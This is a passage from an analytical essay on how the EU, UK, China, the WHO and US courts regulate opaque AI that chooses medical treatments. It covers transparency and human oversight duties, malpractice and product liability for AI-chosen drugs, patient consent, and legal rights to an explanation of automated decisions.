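The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this applies when an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment. Organisations called notified bodies carry out these assessments. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment, so a system that chooses drugs would normally be high-risk.

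Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may be dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".

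That qualification can be read in two ways when a system is opaque. On a strict reading, one could argue that nobody can interpret a drug recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. On a more lenient reading, a doctor can interpret it well enough if she knows that the system is right for 95% of patients like hers and unreliable for patients with kidney failure. The lenient reading seems to fit the text better, since most of the information on the list is about performance and limits. But the technical standards that would define the duty more precisely are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for changing the Act.

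Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires measures that keep them aware of automation bias. This duty is sensible, but awareness alone isn't enough, as shown by the trained physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

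Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a doctor doesn't have to approve every decision. An insulin pump, for example, may change the dose every five minutes if the wearer can stop it. Oversight is harder when an AI chooses a cancer drug for unknown reasons. The doctor can refuse the drug, which satisfies part of Article 14, but she may have no medical basis for deciding whether to refuse.

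Device law applies alongside the AI Act. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a maker must evaluate clinical evidence, show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks, and keep collecting data once it is on sale. A transparent device with poor results would therefore fail, as would an accurate one that nobody could oversee. EU medicines law also defines a prescription as something a qualified professional issues, so a chatbot can't become a prescriber just by meeting the AI Act's requirements.

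The high-risk duties for medical devices don't apply until 2 August 2028. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, postponed them by a year. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI used in areas such as employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027.

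Medical devices are in Section A of the AI Act's first annex, so makers must satisfy the Act's full high-risk requirements as well as device law. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move them to Section B, but they remain in Section A. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains that the move would have made device law the main route to compliance, with only some provisions of the AI Act applying directly.

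Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that go with it. The industry wanted a single set of rules, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expressed disappointment after negotiators dropped the change in May. Machinery did get an exemption after pressure from Germany.

Medical devices therefore remain in Section A, but this may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to simplify device law, would also change the annex. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warns that the proposal may free medical devices from the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular duties if device law already provides equal protection.

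The Commission's proposal could weaken Articles 13 and 14, which cover transparency and human oversight. Device law already requires evidence of performance, so a duty to provide more of it could easily be called a duplicate. The transparency and oversight duties go further than device law, and patients would lose more if the proposal removed them without adding similar duties to device law.

### Britain, China and the World Health Organization

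The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 13 for medical AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under device rules from 2002, which put much software in the lowest class, where makers can certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test how existing rules apply to new kinds of AI.

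In 2024 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage makers to describe a model's logic when that information is available, so they allow for models whose logic nobody can describe. British law is much stricter about who may prescribe. Only an authorised practitioner, such as a doctor, dentist or qualified nurse or pharmacist, may prescribe a prescription-only medicine, and software does not qualify.

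China has the most explicit ban. Its National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules for online care forbid AI to impersonate or replace the doctor. The doctor who sees the patient must issue the prescription personally, and AI must not be used to generate prescriptions automatically. A doctor may apparently still ask an AI for advice and then write the prescription herself, so she could comply with the rules but defeat their purpose by copying the advice without thinking.

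The Chinese rules cover online care, so they don't necessarily apply to hospital research such as the trial of daGOAT, in which the AI's prescription went ahead unless a doctor stopped it. China also regulates medical AI as a device. Under guidance from 2021, software that advises on drugs or treatment plans goes into the highest-risk class if its algorithm isn't established in medicine. A system that chose drugs in a way no doctor could follow would almost certainly be new enough to fall into that class, and its maker would have to provide evidence that it is safe and effective.

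*Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, the World Health Organization's (WHO) non-binding 2021 guidance, recommends that people stay in control of medical decisions and that AI be as explainable as possible, in terms its audience can understand. The WHO acknowledged that the most accurate system may not be the easiest to explain. It also called for rigorous testing in the settings where people will use the system. A health ministry could cite the guidance to reject an opaque system, or to accept one after good trials. The WHO gave no formula for how much accuracy is worth giving up for an explanation.

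The table compares the main regimes. Proposals that are not law are marked as such.

| Regime | An explanation? | A human decision? | Evidence of performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Yes, the basis must be open to review | Yes, by a clinician | Makers should describe it, but the FDA doesn't review it |
| US device review | Not as a general rule | Depends on the device | Yes, more for higher risks |
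| Illinois therapy law | No | Yes | No |
| H.R. 238 (bill) | No | No | Through FDA authorisation |
| Cicero Institute (model bill) | No, but patients must know an AI is treating them | Not at the highest level of autonomy | Yes, against human benchmarks |
| EU AI Act (from August 2028) and device law | Enough transparency to interpret the output | Someone must be able to override or stop it | Yes |
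| United Kingdom | No general duty | Yes, for prescriptions | Yes, though some makers certify their own software |
| China | Not under the rules described here | Yes, for online prescriptions | Yes, for devices |
| WHO (not binding) | As far as possible | People should stay in control | Yes |

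## Who is liable, and what must the patient be told?

A regulator can decide whether an AI may treat patients, but if the treatment goes wrong, a court may have to decide who pays. Suppose a man has an autoimmune disease that is damaging his kidneys, and nearly all doctors would give him the standard drug. An AI picks a drug that doctors normally use for a different disease, and his doctor can't work out why. The man takes it, and his liver fails.

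### If the doctor follows the AI

To win a malpractice case, the man generally has to prove that his doctor's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused his injury. Courts have traditionally set the standard by asking what competent doctors do in the same situation. Few would have prescribed this drug, so his doctor has to justify it. Doctors often prescribe drugs for diseases the drugs weren't approved to treat, but they can usually give a medical reason. His doctor can only say that the software chose this one, which won't help her unless competent doctors would have relied on that software.

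The doctor's best defence is therefore evidence about the AI's results. If a good trial had shown that patients with the same disease did better on the AI's choices, an expert could testify that it was reasonable for her to follow them. Some American courts accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors support. English courts accept one that a responsible body of doctors supports, but since the *Bolitho* judgment of 1997 they can reject those doctors' opinion if it has no logical basis. A strong record with similar patients would probably count as a logical basis even if nobody could explain this particular choice, though a strong record with other diseases probably wouldn't.

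Blackman and Veerapen compare an opaque recommendation to a clinical guideline and argue that opacity does not stop a doctor from exercising due diligence. The comparison only partly helps the doctor, because a guideline names the patients it applies to and a court can question the doctors who wrote it.

The AI may also be irrelevant. If the drug's label recommends regular liver tests and she didn't order them, the man could win without mentioning the AI.

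### If the doctor refuses

Suppose instead that she gives him the standard drug, his kidneys fail, and he learns from his record that the AI had recommended something else. Price, Gerke and Cohen analysed cases like this in *JAMA* in 2019 and concluded that a doctor who gives standard care will generally avoid liability, even if the AI's unusual recommendation would have been better. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, and patients may miss out on better treatments.

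This protection may weaken. In 1974 Washington State's highest court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although hardly any eye doctors tested people her age. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a standard based on competent care, under which a jury can find that a customary practice isn't good enough. If most doctors start to follow a particular AI, following it will become the custom. A doctor who refused its advice would then have to justify herself, which is hard when she can't see what the advice rests on. Blackman and Veerapen quote writers who fear that doctors will protect themselves by following the AI dogmatically.

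### How jurors might judge her

In the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent, and they may not share the lawyers' view that standard care is legally safe. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in 2021 with 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to provide standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care gave doctors no similar protection.

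Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist worked without AI, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI found it. The 73% fell to about 49% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Information about an AI's performance may therefore protect a doctor who had good reason to overrule it.

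Participants in both experiments read short scenarios online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. A judge may also end a real case before it reaches a jury if no expert will testify that the doctor's care was poor. The radiologist's mistake was also unusually clear, since everyone knew afterwards that the bleed was there, whereas nobody could be as sure that the man's kidneys would have survived on the AI's drug.

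### If no doctor took part

Now suppose an app questions the man, chooses the unusual drug and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. He has to make any claim against the people and companies responsible for the AI, because the AI isn't a legal person and can't be sued.

If the supervising prescriber never saw the patient's prescription, the patient would have to show that she supervised the system badly, for example by ignoring earlier reports of liver damage. If she reviewed the prescription three days later and missed an obvious danger, she might be liable, but only for the harm that stopping the drug at that point would have prevented.

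A clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but software isn't an employee. The man could instead argue that the clinic itself was careless, for example because it bought a system that nobody had tested on his disease, switched off a warning, or had no one available when he reported that his skin was turning yellow. He could prove any of these without knowing how the AI chose the drug.

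The maker is the more obvious party to sue, and in telehealth the same company may run the clinic. Utah's agreements with such companies waive some rules on prescribing but don't shield them from lawsuits. In the United States, a maker of drugs or devices can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom courts call the "learned intermediary". If no doctor is involved, the maker would presumably have to warn the patient directly.

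A court would also need a standard for judging an AI that acts alone. The company offering the AI might show that 4% of its patients suffer serious harm, compared with 6% of patients who see doctors. This would be good evidence that it was reasonable to offer the service. But a doctor can't excuse one careless prescription by showing that her other patients did well, and it is unclear why a company should be able to.

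Clinicians tend to think that organisations should be responsible for autonomous systems. LaRocco and colleagues gave their 136 prescribers four cases in which AI prescribing had gone wrong and asked them to rate the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. The prescribers held health systems, regulators and AI companies more responsible than the physician or the patient. They accepted more responsibility themselves if the AI had passed the case to a clinician who agreed with its choice. LaRocco and colleagues propose a similar division for the law, in which the clinician is liable for her choice between reasonable treatments, and the developer is liable if the AI acted with too little information about that kind of patient. This seems fair, but it requires a system that can distinguish the two situations.

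### Why opacity makes a claim hard to prove

If the man sues the maker over a defective product, he has to show that the AI had a defect that caused his injury. Showing that the AI chose the drug that damaged his liver isn't enough. A system that chooses well for 98% of patients isn't necessarily defective just because it chose badly for him. And if a well-designed system would have picked the same drug, the defect didn't cause his injury.

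Nobody can point to the faulty numbers in a neural network the way an engineer can open a faulty insulin pump and find the broken valve. Many American states also expect the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. The claimant might be able to do this if the system had no hard stop for patients with liver disease, but it would be much harder if the fault lay somewhere in the training data.

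An expert may still be able to show what caused the choice by rerunning the case. Suppose the AI had received another patient's kidney results. The expert runs the same version 100 times with the wrong results, and it picks the unusual drug 70 times. In another 100 runs with the right results, it picks that drug 20 times. On the simplest assumption, the error accounts for 50 of the 70 choices, or about 71%. This works only if the company has kept that version of the AI and everything it received, and if somebody suspects the kidney results.

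The man also has to show that the drug harmed him, when other things can damage a liver. Suppose 4% of patients like him suffer liver failure on the standard drug and 6% on the AI's drug. About four of every six patients who suffer liver failure on the AI's drug would have suffered it on the standard drug too, so the chance that the choice of drug caused his injury is only about one in three. American civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, so he would need to show that the AI's drug more than doubled the risk. If the drug is an unusual one, there may be no data on patients like him.

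### The position in American courts

There are few precedents. Mello and Guha reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 finding only 51 American court decisions about physical injuries linked to software, in medicine and elsewhere. Judges have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a claimant who can't use product liability law usually has to prove negligence. In May 2025, however, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, to go ahead. The ruling came early in the case and concerned an app for conversation, not medical treatment.

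FDA review can also block claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk device bars most state-law claims about its design and warnings. Claims are less often blocked if the FDA cleared the device because it resembled an older one. A patient harmed by medical AI might therefore have a weaker claim against its maker if the FDA reviewed the AI more thoroughly.

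The Texas lawsuits over TruDi, the sinus surgery system, may clarify how courts treat errors that claimants attribute to AI. They won't establish who is liable when no human makes the decision, because a surgeon operated on both women in these cases.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU has tried to make these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Makers are liable for harm caused by their defective products even if they weren't careless.

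The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A hospital that builds an AI for its own use is a manufacturer too. If a manufacturer built its system on another company's defective model, the patient may be able to claim compensation from both.

Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts haven't settled whether the maker of an advisory AI could likewise argue that its treatment advice is just information. The argument looks weak, because the directive names AI systems as software and the defect would be in the system that produced the advice.

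Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's introduction adds that warnings can't make a defective product safe, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. An older AI isn't defective just because a better one is on the market.

If the man presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of his case. Disclosure must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, such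 as a legal requirement to have a means of recording how it operates.

The most important provision for opaque systems applies when the evidence still isn't enough. If technical complexity makes the man's case excessively difficult to prove, he has to show only that the product was likely to be defective or that the defect was a likely cause of his injury. The court then presumes the defect or the causal link unless the maker rebuts it. He doesn't have to explain the AI's inner workings, or why they make his case hard to prove.

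This helps most in countries that normally demand near certainty. It may do little for a man whose evidence gives a one in three chance that the drug harmed him, because "likely" probably means a higher chance than that. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so claimants there may qualify for the presumption more easily.

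The maker also has a defence that could help it in cases involving opaque AI. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. A maker might argue that no one could have predicted the model's choice because no one can trace how it reaches its decisions. A patient could reply that ordinary testing would have revealed the defect. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the statement that makers are liable for unexpected behaviour. Countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this.

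A doctor's approval doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. If a defective AI and a careless doctor both contributed to the injury, the patient can recover full compensation from the maker, which can then seek a share of it from the doctor under national law. This partly answers the complaint that human review moves the blame to doctors. A contract can't limit the patient's rights.

Many countries were late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, while 13 countries, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany had published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. German courts can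 also order third parties, which could include the company that developed the underlying model, to disclose evidence. But third parties may withhold trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

If a country has no new law in place, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges should interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. AI systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially updated system counts as a new product. Great Britain keeps rules based on the 1985 directive while its Law Commission reviews them.

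Negligence claims against doctors and clinics remain under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act can't replace such rules because it doesn't give the man in this example a claim for compensation.

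### Three things to tell the patient

The man might also complain that nobody told him how the drug was chosen. Doctors normally have to explain a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives before a patient can give valid consent. When they use an opaque AI, they might also tell him that it chose the drug, how well it performs, and why it made that choice.

A clinic can always tell a patient that an AI made the treatment decision. Texas requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Since 2021, French law has required doctors to tell patients when they use a device based on machine learning. Elsewhere, patients often don't find out. Brown and Yamoah report that people in Tanzania whose chest X-rays are read by tuberculosis software aren't told that an AI was used, what its error rate is, or how to ask for a human check. Clinics could tell them all of this without explaining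 individual results.

If somebody has tested the AI, the doctor can tell the patient how well it performs. For example, she might say that 24 of 400 patients with his disease suffered serious harm when the AI chose their treatment, compared with 32 of 400 under usual care. She should add that only nine patients in the AI group took the drug it has picked for him. Otherwise, he could mistake evidence about the system for evidence about the drug. If there has been no such trial, she can say so.

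If the AI's reasoning is opaque, nobody can tell the patient why it chose a particular drug. The doctor can give her own reasons for accepting the choice and say what the developers trained the AI to achieve. Knowing the training goal is useful if, for instance, the AI was trained only to prolong survival and the patient cares more about staying well enough to work. But if the doctor presents a plausible post hoc explanation as the real reason, she may mislead him about what he is agreeing to.

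It is disputed whether a patient can give valid consent without knowing the real reason for a treatment. Blackman and Veerapen say he can, because consent has never required patients or doctors to know how a treatment works. They add that a doctor with other grounds for the treatment can explain those, while a doctor with none couldn't assess the AI's explanation anyway. Doctors also treat patients whose disease has no known cause, and few people think this invalidates the patients' consent.

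The comparison leaves out that doctors can tell a patient why he is getting a drug even when they can't say how it works, as with lithium. The man with kidney disease can't learn why he should take an unusual drug instead of the standard one that nearly everyone like him takes. Some of the writers Blackman and Veerapen review argue that patients need such reasons to weigh a recommendation against their own values.

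I think the patient's consent can still be valid if he knows that nobody can explain the AI's decision, understands the evidence and the alternatives, and can choose the standard drug. He would want to know that there is no explanation. In the UK, and in roughly half of American states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important, which may well include the lack of an explanation. In many other states, the duty depends on what doctors customarily disclose, so a doctor there might not have to mention the AI if few of her colleagues do.

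Even if the doctor should have told him, the patient usually has to prove that he, or a reasonable patient, would then have refused the drug. Consent also doesn't excuse negligence, so a signed form won't usually protect the doctor if no competent doctor would have offered him the drug.

### Legal rights to an explanation

Some laws give patients a right to an explanation even if they don't sue. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If such a decision is based on health data, it generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient can also contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the patient to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

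These rights clearly matter if an app prescribes alone, and a doctor's involvement doesn't always remove them. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) cites European guidance that routine approval doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. It also discusses a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A doctor who can't judge an AI's choices and nearly always accepts them could be in the same position as those lenders. She could avoid this by making her own decision before she looks at the AI's, but the paper notes that the AI then saves her no time.

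In February 2025, the Court explained what Article 15 requires in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

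A company can meet part of this duty even if its model is opaque. It could rerun the man's case with normal kidney function and tell him whether the AI would then have chosen the standard drug. The judgment was about credit, so courts still have to decide how much detail a patient can demand.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, whereas medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. Annex III does include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so a patient could have a right to know why he had to wait, but not why an AI chose a drug that harmed him.

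Section 65 of Quebec's Law 5, which was written for healthcare, applies when a health body makes a decision "based exclusively on automated processing". The body must tell the patient this by the time it informs him of the decision. If he asks, it must also give him the information it used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters behind the decision. He can have the information corrected and put his view to a staff member who can review the decision.

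Noë and colleagues think this right will either have no effect or do harm. If courts read "exclusively" literally, a doctor's review removes the duty to explain, and most current medical AI falls outside the law. If courts read it more broadly, doctors will have to explain systems they didn't build or train. Even the manufacturer may not fully understand a system that keeps learning. Doctors explain blood tests without describing the chemistry, and Noë and colleagues think they should be able to discuss AI in much the same way.

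A doctor can't supply these reasons by herself, but section 65 puts the duty on the health body, which could require the manufacturer to provide the explanation as a condition of buying the system. The manufacturer could list the data the system used and test which changes to that data would have altered the choice, as in the European credit case. Quebec's courts would have to decide whether this counts as the "reasons" for an opaque decision. If the system keeps learning, the manufacturer would also have to save the version used for each patient, because a later version might choose a different drug.
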